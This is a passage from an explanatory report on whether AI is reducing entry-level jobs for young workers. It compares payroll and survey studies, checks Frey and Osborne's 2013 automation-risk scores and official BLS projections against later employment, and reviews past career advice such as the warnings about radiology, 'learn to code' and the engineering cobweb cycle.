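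Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same regression on ADP's records and got the opposite result. The AI effect grew when they added remote work, and the remote-work effect vanished. Lambert and Schindler use online résumés and a commercial classification of seniority, whereas the ADP analysis uses payrolls and age, and nobody has yet shown which difference matters. Because AI exposure and remote work overlap so much, the result depends on the few occupations where they differ. In ADP's data, young people's employment also grew more slowly in AI-exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, though older software was already reducing employment in some of these jobs.

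Unemployment among American graduates under 29 averaged 3.1 per cent in 2017–19 and 3.7 per cent in 2022–25. In *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026) estimate that remote work explains 64 per cent of the increase up to 2024. They also studied a large company that hired fewer inexperienced people while its offices were closed and hired more of them again after reopening, except for teams spread across several sites.

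Remote work explains a step up in youth unemployment better than a gap that keeps growing. ADP's gap for young workers between the most and least exposed fifths averaged about 13 points in 2024 and had reached about 20 by mid-2026. Employers may have been slow to adjust to remote work, but the longer the gap keeps widening, the less likely remote work seems as a full explanation.

### Other firms, surveys and countries

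ADP's customers are larger than the average American firm. The gap is much smaller in the national American Community Survey, at about 2 points between the most and least exposed fifths from 2022 to 2024, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The two sources agree closely on professional services, information and finance, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. Computing and quantitative degrees often lead to these sectors. The sources disagree most about education, health and public administration.

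Exposure scores measure what AI could do. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) instead studies firms that have adopted it, identified by their job postings for roles dedicated to bringing generative AI into the firm's work. It found 10,433 adopters among about 281,000 American firms. Within six quarters from the start of 2023, junior employment at the adopters fell by about 9 per cent relative to other firms, mainly through slower hiring, while senior employment continued on its earlier trend.

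The comparison reflects AI use more directly than an exposure score does, but firms choose whether to adopt AI. Those that adopted remote work were also more likely to adopt AI, so this design doesn't fully separate the effects of the two. Hosseini and Lichtinger note that the fall came surprisingly early if automation caused it. Employers may have stopped hiring for work they expected AI to do soon, and if they expected too much, some of the jobs could return.

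Employers report a more positive picture. The Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) describes a Strada Institute survey of nearly 1,500 executives and recruitment heads. Among employers that had at least explored AI, 46 per cent had increased entry-level hiring in 2025 and 13 per cent had reduced it. These figures are shares of employers rather than jobs, and one large firm can cut more jobs than dozens of small ones add.

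Outside the United States, the decline in junior hiring is clearer than its cause. In all four countries Lambert and Schindler studied, the junior share of new hires has fallen roughly 8 to 11 points below its 2019 level. They also describe a British study by Klein Teeselink (2025), in which firms highly exposed to AI cut employment, mostly in junior posts. The clearest null result comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of AI use to official employment records. Iscenko and Curto Millet report that early-career employment fell there too, but AI adoption did not explain the fall, and the estimated effects on pay and hours were precisely zero. The Danish results cover only the first two years after ChatGPT's release, when the American decline, after adjustment for firm-level effects, was just becoming visible.

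### What people learn in junior jobs

Missing out on a first job lowers pay in later years too. Emanuel and colleagues cite research showing that people who start looking for work in a weak market earn less and advance more slowly than similar people who start in a better one. A bad start therefore lowers many of the later terms in the present-value formula as well as the first.

A degree mostly teaches codified knowledge, the kind that can be written down. Workers gain tacit knowledge, such as how to sense that a patient is getting worse or that a client has asked for the wrong thing, through practice and by watching experienced people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge more easily, which would partly explain why it hurts beginners and spares their seniors. In their data, young people's employment has grown more slowly in occupations that rely heavily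 on codified knowledge, but this link is not statistically significant after adjusting for education.

In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2026) models what happens next. People live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Each novice does routine work for one expert and ends up exactly as skilled as that expert. Novices accept low pay to work for the best experts, but their pay cannot fall below zero and they cannot borrow against skills they have yet to acquire, so they can offer only their labour in exchange for being taught.

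Suppose two top experts, each with a skill of 10, employ four novices each. Machines take over half of the routine work, so each expert needs only two. The other four novices find jobs with weaker experts, who have a skill of 6 and previously could not afford to hire. Output rises at once because more experts are now producing. All eight novices still have jobs, but the next generation of experts has an average skill of 8 instead of 10. The top experts have no reason to prevent this, since they don't receive the future earnings that their teaching creates.

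The same technology can have the opposite effect. If automation saves the top experts enough supervision time to run three times as many projects, each expert will need six novices instead of four, and the experts' skill will spread faster. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the gloomier case better, but nobody has yet tracked which employers the displaced beginners went to. The model also assumes that people can acquire tacit knowledge only by working alongside an expert. Emanuel and colleagues found some support for this at one company, where staff who had sat near their teammates received more feedback and later produced better work. If AI could teach some of that knowledge, the loss would be smaller.

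### What this means for a job five years away

The student can reasonably infer that a fall in hiring affects beginners before experienced workers, so a 45-year-old programmer with a secure job is a poor guide to her chances. She also has reason to ask how each option would give her supervised practice. The apprenticeship and the nursing degree include it, while with the computing or quantitative degree she would depend much more on finding an employer willing to take a beginner.

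She can infer much less about any single occupation. About 30 per cent of the occupations in the fifth most exposed to AI employed more young people in June 2026 than in November 2022, while about 40 per cent of those in the least exposed fifth employed the same number or fewer.

She also cannot reliably project the gap forward. At the past year's pace, it would reach about 36 per cent by the time she graduated in 2030, but that assumes the cause persists, and researchers still disagree about what it is. Some junior jobs could return if employers manage remote teams better or decide they cut too soon. More capable AI could remove others, including some that now look safe. In their August summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that they do not know whether the pattern will accelerate, stabilise or reverse.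 Its effect on lifetime earnings is even less certain, because the oldest of the workers who were 22 to 25 when ChatGPT appeared are only about 30 now.

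## How well earlier automation forecasts picked the shrinking jobs

We can now check some older forecasts against what happened, though not yet economists' forecasts for 2030. The best known is from 2013, when two Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated that 47 per cent of American employment was at high risk of automation. They scored hundreds of occupations individually, so we can test how well they predicted where jobs would shrink, which is the question the student faces.

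Earlier warnings about automation were mostly about how many jobs would be lost. In the 1950s and 1960s, some observers argued that computers and industrial automation could cause massive job losses. Congress held hearings, government economists carried out a series of studies, and a national commission set up by the president published a multi-volume report in 1966. Handel (2022), in a Bureau of Labor Statistics study of occupations thought to be at risk, recounts that the issue faded when growth picked up in the late 1960s and unemployment fell to 3.5 per cent. Low unemployment was reassuring about jobs in general, but it didn't help someone leaving school in 1966 work out which trades to avoid.

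### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 per cent

In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) started with 70 occupations they felt confident classifying. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read each occupation's description in the O*NET database and asked whether state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do the work, given enough data. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought machines could do all of its tasks, and a 0 otherwise. The 37 occupations that got a 1 included cashiers, taxi drivers, loan officers and accountants, while nurses, plumbers, lawyers and clergy were among those that got a 0.

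They then chose nine O*NET ratings to measure three kinds of work that they expected machines to find hard:

- **Perception and manipulation:** finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces.
- **Creative intelligence:** originality and knowledge of the fine arts.
- **Social intelligence:** social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others.

A statistical model learned how these ratings related to the 70 labels and applied the pattern to 702 occupations. It gave each occupation a score, f, which was high if its ratings resembled those of occupations labelled 1. A standard formula turned the score into a probability:

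P = 1/(1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of 2 gives 0.88. Frey and Osborne classed an occupation as high risk if its probability was 0.7 or above and low risk if it was below 0.3. In 2010, high-risk occupations made up 47 per cent of employment, medium-risk occupations 19 per cent and low-risk occupations 33 per cent.

The researchers tested the model by training it on half the labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this with 100 random splits. Given one occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, it ranked the pair correctly about 89 per cent of the time. This shows the labels followed a consistent pattern, but not that they were right. If the researchers had misjudged accountants, the model would have repeated the mistake for similar occupations.

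Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, argue that the forecasters misjudged accountants, whose O*NET tasks include interviewing staff and advising managers. The forecasters also assumed that data would be available, but the workers whom machines would replace were often the ones collecting it. Of the 13 non-routine white-collar occupations labelled automatable, 12 rate average or higher for gathering information.

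Frey and Osborne listed dexterity as an obstacle to automation, yet their model gave higher risks to jobs that need more of it. Coelli and Borland trace this contradiction mainly to the hand-assigned labels used to train the model. The headline share of employees at high risk also depends heavily on the probability cut-off used. In Coelli and Borland's recalculation, it is 64 per cent with a cut-off of 0.5 and 31 per cent with a cut-off of 0.9.

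### What they claimed about timing

Frey and Osborne described 47 per cent of jobs as "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They did not estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate, and they left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance. People often misreport the figure as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear within 20 years.

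They did invite a stronger reading, though, by suggesting that the probabilities could be treated as "a rough timeline", with machines likely to replace the highest-risk occupations relatively soon. Transport, office and production work would go first. Progress would then slow while engineers worked on dexterity, and creative and social work would come last. They inferred the slowdown from a gap in the results, where few occupations had middling probabilities. Coelli and Borland think the method produced the gap, because a model of this kind tends to push probabilities towards 0 or 1 when about half of its training labels are 1s.

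The forecast's two-decade window runs from 2013 to 2033, so it is too early to conclude that the jobs could not be automated in that time. But if the scores usefully predicted which jobs would disappear first, high-risk occupations should already have done worse than the rest.

### Tests of the ranking

Coelli and Borland compared automation-risk scores with employment growth in 701 American occupations from 2013 to 2018. Employment in high-risk occupations grew only a little more slowly than in the others, by about 7 per cent compared with about 11 per cent. The number of personal care aides, a high-risk occupation, nearly doubled to over 2 million.

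Economists had long sorted jobs by whether the work is routine and whether it is manual or mental, and this predicted employment growth better than the Frey and Osborne scores did. Routine mental work, mostly in offices and sales, grew by only about 1 per cent over the five years, while each of the other three groups grew by 11 to 12 per cent. Once Coelli and Borland allowed for these groups, the scores had no clear relationship with employment growth.

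*Oops*, a simpler check by the technology think tank ITIF in 2022, reports a correlation of about 0.26 between Frey and Osborne's risk scores and job losses from 2013 to 2021. The number of insurance underwriters, which it lists as the highest-risk occupation, grew by 16.4 per cent, while the number of recreational therapists, the lowest-risk, fell by 8.9 per cent. ITIF unfairly treats Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent figure as a failed forecast of job losses, but the correlation is a reasonable test of their ranking.

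The scores look better in Atalay (2020), in *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. To compare the three results, let R² be the share of the variation in occupations' growth that the scores account for. Compared with assuming that every occupation will grow at the average rate, using the scores then reduces the typical error by:

1 − √(1 − R²)

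| Test | Period | Occupations | R² | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coelli and Borland | 2013–18 | 701 | 2.4% | 1% |
| ITIF | 2013–21 | Over 600 | About 7% | 3% |
| Atalay | 2010–19 | 100 broad groups | 18.5% | 10% |

The difference seems more likely to come from how Atalay grouped occupations than from his earlier starting date, because Coelli and Borland got an even weaker result when they began in 2010. Atalay combined detailed occupations into 100 groups, which averages out many of the peculiarities of small ones, and he notes that every measure he tried predicts less well at the finer level. The scores would therefore have helped somewhat in choosing between health care and office work, but very little in choosing between two particular occupations.

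Handel followed 27 occupations that well-known works on automation had used as examples. Their combined employment grew by 7.5 per cent between 2008 and 2018, slightly faster than American employment as a whole. Employment grew by 13.9 per cent in the ten occupations he judged exposed mainly to newer AI and robots, but by only 2.7 per cent in the 17 that older computing had already affected.

Some occupations shrank at least partly for reasons other than automation, which makes a correct prediction of their decline weaker evidence for a theory of automation. The number of telemarketers halved, as Frey and Osborne's score would suggest, but Handel reports that government researchers mostly blame "do not call" registers and caller ID. They attribute much of the 41 per cent decline in the narrow occupation of "computer programmer" to work moving abroad.

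Radiologists have often been cited as an example of a job threatened by AI since 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that they would fare poorly over the next five to ten years. The number of radiologists in the United States rose from 36,493 that year to 37,068 in 2019. AI had become good at reading scans, but radiologists also do other work, and demand for health care was growing.

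### The record from 2019 to 2024

Those tests mostly predate generative AI. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, July 2026) checked the same scores against changes in employment from 2019 to 2024. On average, employment fell by 3 per cent in high-risk occupations and 6 per cent in moderate-risk ones, and rose by 8 per cent in low-risk ones.

Their sample of 70 occupations comes from the 40 highest and 40 lowest on a newer exposure score, based on use of Microsoft's Copilot, so it leaves out the occupations in between. These are not the 70 occupations that Frey and Osborne labelled. The averages also give every occupation the same weight, so fashion and other models count as much as customer service representatives, of whom there were about 3 million in 2019.

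Employment of models rose by 131 per cent, which pulls up the high-risk average. Without them, that average drops to about −6 per cent, the same as for moderate risk. Medians are less sensitive to such outliers. In the published figures, they are −3.5 per cent for high risk, −7.5 for moderate and +0.5 for low. Low-risk occupations still did best, but by a smaller margin, and there is no sign that high-risk occupations did worse than moderate-risk ones.

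Half of the low-risk occupations lost jobs, compared with 21 of the 36 high-risk ones (58%). Picking an occupation from the low-risk list would have only slightly improved someone's odds of avoiding a decline. The period also includes the pandemic, and Broady and colleagues don't claim that automation caused the changes.

### Creative and language work

Frey and Osborne's biggest technical mistake was to underestimate how well computers would handle words and ideas. They thought a computer would need knowledge as rich as a person's even to make a subtle joke, and they expected highly creative occupations to remain safe for decades. Broady and colleagues cite an experiment by Gorenz and Schwarz (2024) in which people rated ChatGPT 3.5's jokes at least as funny as jokes by humans. They also cite Schlegel and colleagues (2025), who found that language models scored 82 per cent on tests of emotional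 intelligence, while people averaged 56 per cent. Frey and Osborne put mathematicians in the low-risk group because their work involves developing new principles, which AI now does too.

Some of their predictions about computer work were right. They wrote that software engineers' work "may soon largely be computerisable", mainly because they expected algorithms to find bugs and choose design settings. But they also expected transport to be in the first wave of automation, and software could write fluently before it could replace most people who drive for a living. Employment of forklift drivers and similar operators, whose risk they put at 0.93, grew by 28 per cent from 2019 to 2024.

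By 2024, the mistake about creative work had not yet caused large errors in the job forecasts. Frey and Osborne gave writers and authors about a 4 per cent risk of automation, and their employment grew by 4 per cent over the five years. Employment fell by 1 per cent for editors and 6 per cent for journalists. It fell by a third for proofreaders, whom Frey and Osborne had rated as high risk.

Whether a forecast looks right can depend on when someone checks it. Employment of translators grew by 49 per cent between 2008 and 2018, even as machine translation improved, and then fell by 9 per cent between 2019 and 2024. A student who looked up translators in 2018 could easily have concluded that the warnings were wrong, just before the occupation began to shrink. Over the same two periods, employment of customer service representatives grew by 32 per cent and then fell by 7 per cent. The figures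 for the two periods come from different data, and neither fall proves that AI was responsible.

### The accuracy of official projections

School counsellors and education planners in the United States rely more on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' ten-year projections. The Bureau first projects how much each industry will produce and how many workers it will need. It then divides those workers among occupations, allowing for some change in each industry's mix of occupations. In a simplified example from Atalay, manufacturing employs half of all workers, and half of its workers are in production jobs. Production jobs are therefore 25 per cent of the total. If manufacturing shrinks to 20 per cent of employment and its mix stays the same, production jobs fall to 10 per cent.

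The official projections take account of trade, ageing and consumer demand as well as technology, and they have predicted growth somewhat better than the automation scores. Atalay found that they accounted for 25.6 per cent of the variation in growth across his 100 groups from 2010 to 2019, which would reduce the typical error by 14 per cent. Adding Frey and Osborne's scores raised the share of variation accounted for to about 34 per cent and the reduction in error to 19 per cent. The scores therefore contained some information that the official projections lacked. In 2010, for example, the Bureau projected 7 per cent growth for telemarketers.

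The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Projections Evaluation*, from April 2026, covers 2014 to 2024. The Bureau correctly projected whether an occupational group would grow or decline 86 per cent of the time. This is only slightly better than predicting growth for all 22 major groups, which would have been right about 82 per cent of the time, because 18 of them grew. Most occupations grow when the economy does.

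A harder test is whether the projections beat the assumption that each occupation will keep its current share of employment. For detailed occupations, the Bureau's total error was only about 7 per cent smaller, and it did better for 475 occupations and worse for 345. Its record varied by field:

| Occupational group | Bureau's error in employment share | Error if share had stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
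| Health practitioners, including nurses | 0.04 points | 0.55 points |
| Health-care support | 0.46 points | 0.02 points |
| Computing and mathematics | 0.45 points | 0.62 points |
| Construction and extraction | 0.03 points | 0.11 points |

The projections also tend to be too cautious. The Bureau expected occupations to grow by 6.5 per cent on average from 2014 to 2024, but they grew by 12.9 per cent. Veneri (1997) found that the projections for 1995 had the right direction for all nine major groups but were also too conservative. According to *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?* (Heppner, 2025), the Bureau has historically underestimated the total shift between occupations by a factor of two to three. It projected 23 per cent growth for data scientists, but their numbers rose by 553 per cent.

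New occupations also make the record harder to judge. When the Bureau of Labor Statistics evaluated its projections for 2012 to 2022, it compared only occupations whose classification codes still matched one to one, which left out reclassified work. Freeman, Ganguli and Handel (2020), in *Within-Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do*, argue that work changes mostly within occupations, so an accurate forecast of the number of nurses could still miss large changes in what nurses do.

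As the Cleveland Fed (2026) points out, official projections are not designed to predict rapid changes such as the sudden emergence of a new technology. Their good record on nurses and other health practitioners reflects a decade in which demand for care mattered more than automation. The student can give that record some weight, but it doesn't show whether the same will be true in the decade after she graduates.

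## How earlier career advice turned out

Advice to avoid a job can be wrong even when it rests on a correct prediction that machines will learn to do one of the job's tasks. Career advice can also change the labour market it describes if enough people follow it. Some of the best-known examples are now old enough to check against what happened.

A fair check needs four pieces of information:

- who gave the advice, and when;
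- what its followers met when they qualified, which for a doctor may be ten years later;
- what they would probably have done otherwise;
- whether the advice worked for the reason given, because advice that worked by luck is a poor guide to the next decision.

The five pieces of advice below are all famous, so they are a biased sample. People remember advice that everyone repeated or that failed badly, and they forget good advice given to one person, such as a teacher talking a pupil out of becoming a travel agent in 1998. The five cases can show how advice goes wrong, but not how often. They also come mainly from one country over overlapping years, so they are not five independent tests.

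### Stop training radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would overtake radiologists within five to ten years and said people should stop training them. In 2025 he clarified that he had meant only image analysis, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates the prediction from the advice. Hinton was an expert on what neural networks would learn to do with a scan, but whether hospitals would need fewer radiologists also depended on matters outside his field.

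Someone who started medical school in the United States that year would have graduated in 2020. Residency, the hospital training that follows, often takes five or six years in radiology, so she would have qualified in 2025 or 2026, just as Hinton's ten years ended. She would have found employers short of staff. The recruitment site RadBoard counted 7,469 radiology vacancies in May 2026, about a fifth of them open for more than 60 days. The number of practising radiologists had grown by about 10 per cent in a decade, while caseloads rose by 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025.

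Radiologists' pay rose too. A survey by the medical publisher Medscape put the average at $571,000 in 2025, up 9 per cent in a year. Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, a summary of a longer article, gives a lower average of $520,000, which was 48 per cent more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by roughly 36 per cent over the same decade, so the real increase was about 9 per cent.

Her alternative was probably another branch of medicine. The longer article, Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, ranks radiology as the second-highest-paid speciality in 2025, so a student who avoided it because of Hinton probably gave up some income but still became a well-paid doctor. A resident physician writing in The New Republic knew "at least a few people" who had chosen careers other than radiology because of predictions like Hinton's. They may have avoided some exhausting work.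 Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist who now runs an AI company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he used to read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift.

Recent figures don't fit well with a claim by Marit Health, a company that publishes doctors' pay, that the prediction caused the shortage by scaring students away. Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026) reports that hospitals offered 1,241 diagnostic radiology training posts in 2026 and filled 97.6 per cent of them, compared with 98.4 per cent of a slightly smaller number in 2025. Despite the lower rate, that is about 20 more trainees. When nearly every post is filled, the number of posts limits supply more than the number of applicants does. The Radiological Society of North America's *As the Radiologist Shortage Continues, The Specialty Copes and Hopes for Change* attributes the shortage to stagnant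 funding for these posts, along with early retirements and more imaging. Students may have been harder to recruit in the late 2010s, which these figures don't cover.

Hinton's remark was in effect advice to the institutions that train doctors. If a medical student followed it, someone else could take the place. A hospital that closed its programme in 2017 would have produced no new radiologists from about 2022, when it needed them, and after reopening the programme it would have had to wait another five years for any.

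Hinton was partly right about the technology. AI models have beaten radiologists on benchmarks since 2017, and American regulators have cleared more than 700 for use. But radiologists spend only 36 per cent of their time interpreting images, and some models lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy when used at a different hospital. Legal rules also limit automation, because the public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

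Some of these explanations may last longer than others. Better models may lose less accuracy between hospitals, and a government could change the payment rule. Someone who starts medical school in 2026 will not finish training in radiology until about 2035, so the good decade since 2016 is weaker evidence about her prospects than it seems. The economist Christoph Herpfer draws a hopeful lesson from radiology for most other jobs, but only for the medium term and a future without human-level AI.

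### Learn to code

From about 2012 to 2020, politicians, technology companies and charities told young people to learn to code. They could point to high pay and rapid hiring, and students responded. *Computer Science Degrees and Technology's Boom-and-Bust Cycle* (Johnson, 2018) reports that American universities awarded about 39,000 computing degrees in 2010 and more than 64,000 in 2016. *Computer Science's Three Booms* (Poleg) shows that by 2022 the number of degrees was nearly double its 2004 peak.

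A student who graduated in computing in 2015 had chosen the subject early in the boom. From 2014 to 2019, the number of young graduates in computing occupations grew four times as fast as the number employed overall, according to Economic Innovation Group's *A viral chart on recent graduate unemployment is misleading*. She had seven years of experience when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the fall in hiring since then has mostly affected beginners.

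A student who graduated in computing in 2025 had probably chosen the subject in 2021, on the same advice as the class of 2015 but with better evidence for it, since she could see how well that class had done. She looked for her first job during the slump in entry-level hiring. In the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's 2024 data, the unemployment rate for graduates aged 22 to 27 was 7 per cent in computer science and 7.8 per cent in computer engineering (Ngo, 2026, *US's computer science grads face 5th-highest unemployment rate*). Only anthropology, at 7.9 per cent, had a higher rate than computer engineering. The New York Fed's rate for all recent graduates was 5.7 per cent in early 2026, though that is more than a year later than the figures by subject.

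These rankings are much less precise than they look. The Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, calculated margins of error for the previous year's figures. Computer engineering had an unemployment rate of 7.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 11 per cent, so the next year's 7.8 per cent is no evidence that things got worse. The think tank also found that 90 per cent of young computing graduates had a job in 2023, a higher share than at any time in the decade before the pandemic. Many of the 2025 graduates have had a hard start, but these figures don't support the idea that a computing degree has become worthless.

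*Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (National Student Clearinghouse Research Center, 2026) shows that computing enrolment fell in autumn 2026 by 12.4 per cent at four-year colleges and 12.3 per cent at two-year colleges, while enrolment in health subjects grew by 6.2 and 4.3 per cent respectively. The labour-market data company Revelio Labs thinks the class of 2026 was probably the peak for computing, and attributes the decline to a shrinking pay advantage. At Stanford, the number of computer science bachelor's degrees fell by almost 14 per cent in 2026 (Bensen, *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford. What comes next?*, 2026).

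Universities had expanded to meet the demand. MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) describes how the growth turned into a nationwide decline. At the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, the number of computer science undergraduates rose from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then fell to 555 in 2025. Carleton College, a small college in Minnesota, had 73 computer science majors in the final year and 34 in the year below. A university can't shrink its teaching staff that quickly, and it may regret doing so if students come back.

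### The cobweb cycle

American computing degrees peaked in 1986, after the arrival of the personal computer, and again in 2004, after the dot-com boom. Economists call this pattern of shortage and glut a cobweb cycle, which arises when students react to pay at the time they choose a field but graduate years later.

The labour economist Richard Freeman worked out the theory for scientists and engineers in the 1970s. The National Academy of Engineering's *Cobweb Model of the Engineering Labor Market* (2018) explains it, starting with the creation of NASA in 1958. Demand for engineers jumped, but universities needed about four years to train more, so employers competed for the existing ones and pay rose. The high pay attracted students. When they graduated, there were more engineers than employers wanted at that pay, so it fell below its long-run level. Fewer people then enrolled, which led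 to another shortage four years later.

Syverson (1988), in *Engineering Undergraduate Enrollment and the Engineering Labor Market*, restates the later version of Freeman's model as two equations:

Eₜ = a₁Sₜ − a₂Aₜ + a₃Eₜ₋₁

Sₜ = −c₀Gₜ + c₁Rₜ + c₂Dₜ

E is the number of first-year engineering students in year t, S is engineers' starting pay, and A is pay in other professions. G is the number of new engineering graduates, R is spending on research and development, and D is the output of durable goods such as machinery. The a's and c's are positive numbers estimated from the data. The cycle arises because this year's graduates (G) were first-year students four or five years ago. A large intake lowers starting pay when it graduates, and the lower pay then reduces the next intake.

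Syverson extended the model to 1986 and found that it tracked first-year enrolment well. Research spending and engineers' relative pay affected enrolment, but the number of 18-year-olds had no significant effect. First-year enrolment rose from about 30,000 to 80,000 during the 1950s, fell sharply in the early 1970s and reached a new peak in 1982.

A simplified version shows whether such swings fade or grow. Suppose pay is g per cent above its long-run level when students choose. For each 1 per cent of extra pay, the workforce ends up s per cent larger. For each 1 per cent cut in pay, employers hire d per cent more people. When the students graduate, the gap between pay and its long-run level will be:

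g′ = −(s/d) × g

If the workforce responds to pay half as strongly as employers do, pay that starts 20 per cent too high will be 10 per cent too low four years later and 5 per cent too high four years after that. If the workforce responds 1.2 times as strongly, pay will instead be 24 per cent too low and then 29 per cent too high, and the swings will keep growing. The market settles down only if employers respond to pay more strongly than the workforce does.

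Freeman's review of the evidence, *Elasticities of Demand for Educated Labor and Elasticities of Supply* (1982), found that the swings among engineers fade. This is a little surprising, because he also found that a lasting 1 per cent rise in a field's pay eventually raises the number of entrants by 3 to 4 per cent. The swings fade because new graduates are a small part of any profession and older specialists rarely retrain. Suppose each graduating class normally equals 3 per cent of the workforce. If pay 20 per cent above normal attracts 60 per cent more students, each enlarged class adds only an extra 1.8 per cent to the workforce. Experienced workers would hardly notice, but 160 graduates would be competing for junior posts that normally attract 100.

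Economists disagree about how naive students are. In the basic cobweb model, students assume that today's pay will last. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, found that a model in which students partly look ahead also fits the American data reasonably well. If they are right, unforeseeable changes in demand explain more of the swings. Some professions may not have the cycle at all. Syverson describes work by Pashigian (1977), who found that the supply of lawyers adjusted too slowly to produce it.

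Employers can also shorten the cycle by recruiting abroad, which the National Academy of Engineering estimates takes no more than a year. Many American students can shorten it by choosing their major after they arrive at university. Carleton's students have until the end of their second year to choose, so they commit only about two years before they graduate. Students who have to accept a place on a named degree at 18 face the full delay.

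### How popular advice weakens itself

The cobweb cycle can happen without career advice, but advice can make it worse. Advice that is sound for one student becomes less sound as more people follow it. *Yes, Supply and Demand Applies to Computer Science Degrees* argues that this happened with "learn to code", though deBoer still considers computing a great field. Public figures often recommend a field after employers complain of a shortage, and by then the extra students may already be in training.

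Sometimes the reported shortage does not exist. American policymakers have worried about a lack of engineers for most of the period since 1945, especially after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. Economists who looked for a shortage in pay and employment data found little sign of one, according to Kuehn and Salzman's *The Engineering Labor Market* (2018). Influential reports repeated the warning in the 2000s, but between 2005 and 2014 pay grew strongly in only a few engineering fields, mainly petroleum. In the same period, President Obama spoke of "a huge demand for engineers", as the engineering education magazine ASEE Prism recounts, and Texas A&M University planned to expand its engineering college from 11,000 students to 25,000 by 2025. A student who hears of a shortage can check whether pay has been rising faster than elsewhere, although the cobweb model implies that a rise may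 be temporary.

Computing in the early 2010s is a less clear case. Hunt (2018), in *Does the Recent Increase in Computer Science Degrees Reflect Increased Demand?*, found that computer science degrees and employment in the field had risen since 2009 while pay had stayed flat. In the two earlier booms, pay had risen first. Growing demand alone should have raised pay this time too, so Hunt concluded that something other than pay was also attracting students. She suggested that after the 2008 recession, students wanted degrees that would protect them from the next one. Campaigns urging people to learn to code may also have contributed, but she didn't test this.

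### Too many coders or too few jobs

New coders could be struggling because too many people learned to code, because AI has reduced the need for them, or both. The number of junior jobs helps to separate these explanations. If there are too many graduates, pay should fall and employers should hire more beginners. If pay doesn't adjust, employers should hire about as many beginners as before, leaving the other graduates unemployed. Junior employment shouldn't fall in either case, so if it does, demand must have fallen.

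The American payroll records described earlier do show such a fall in exposed occupations like software engineering, with little change in relative pay. But young workers' employment fell in customer service too, where there had been no national campaign to train more staff. The timing also fits the glut explanation poorly, because computing degrees had been rising since 2010 and the decline began only in 2022.

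The Economic Innovation Group's figures suggest that the glut of graduates played a larger role. In the government household survey it used, the number of young graduates in computing occupations levelled off during 2023 and 2024 instead of falling. Steady employment combined with ever larger graduating classes would be enough to raise unemployment. The survey includes few young graduates in these occupations, so its estimates are uncertain, and the payroll records cover mostly larger firms. If the payroll records are closer to the truth, falling demand caused most of the rise in unemployment and the glut added to it, but if the household survey is closer, the glut could account for much of the rise.

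AI isn't necessarily the cause of falling demand either. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that employers in every industry are hiring less while workers hold on to their jobs, and that the information sector employs only 2.3 per cent of young graduates. This is a good reason not to blame AI for graduate unemployment in general, but a weaker one for coders, who depend on that sector more than most. Interest rates and remote work may also have reduced demand, mainly before 2024. The glut also makes any loss of junior posts to AI worse, since the same loss hurts a large class more than a small one.

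The previous bust shows that computing can slump badly for reasons other than AI. Computer science enrolment at research universities in the United States and Canada fell from nearly 24,000 in 2000 to just over 12,000 in 2005 and did not return to its old level until 2014, according to Slashdot's *Computer Science Enrollments Match NASDAQ's Rises and Fall* (2015). *Workforce Trends in Computer Science* (2018) shows that computing workers' earnings fell relative to other graduates' until 2006 and then recovered. Advice in 2005 to avoid computing would have matched the mood of the time and steered people away from a field that was about to recover.

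If the current slump is mainly a glut, a student who starts a computing degree in autumn 2026 could benefit. They would graduate around 2030 in a smaller class, and junior hiring should improve as classes shrink. If AI is the main cause, employers may cut junior posts faster than students leave the subject. A class that is 12 per cent smaller is better off only if openings fall by less than 12 per cent. Slides on the National Academies' *Computer Science Degrees*, which considered overshooting before the present bust, add that a glut does more harm if computing graduates do badly in other occupations. Even in 2014, by Hunt's count, only 51 per cent of employed computer science graduates aged 22 to 26 worked in computing.

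### Truck driving and non-routine work

Economists and technologists gave opposite advice about truck driving within about ten years. In 2003 the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers replace people in routine tasks, those a programmer can write down as explicit rules, and help people with non-routine problem solving and communication. They classed truck driving as non-routine manual work, which they expected computers to hardly affect. By the mid-2010s self-driving prototypes had changed many minds, and commentators were warning young people that driving had no future.

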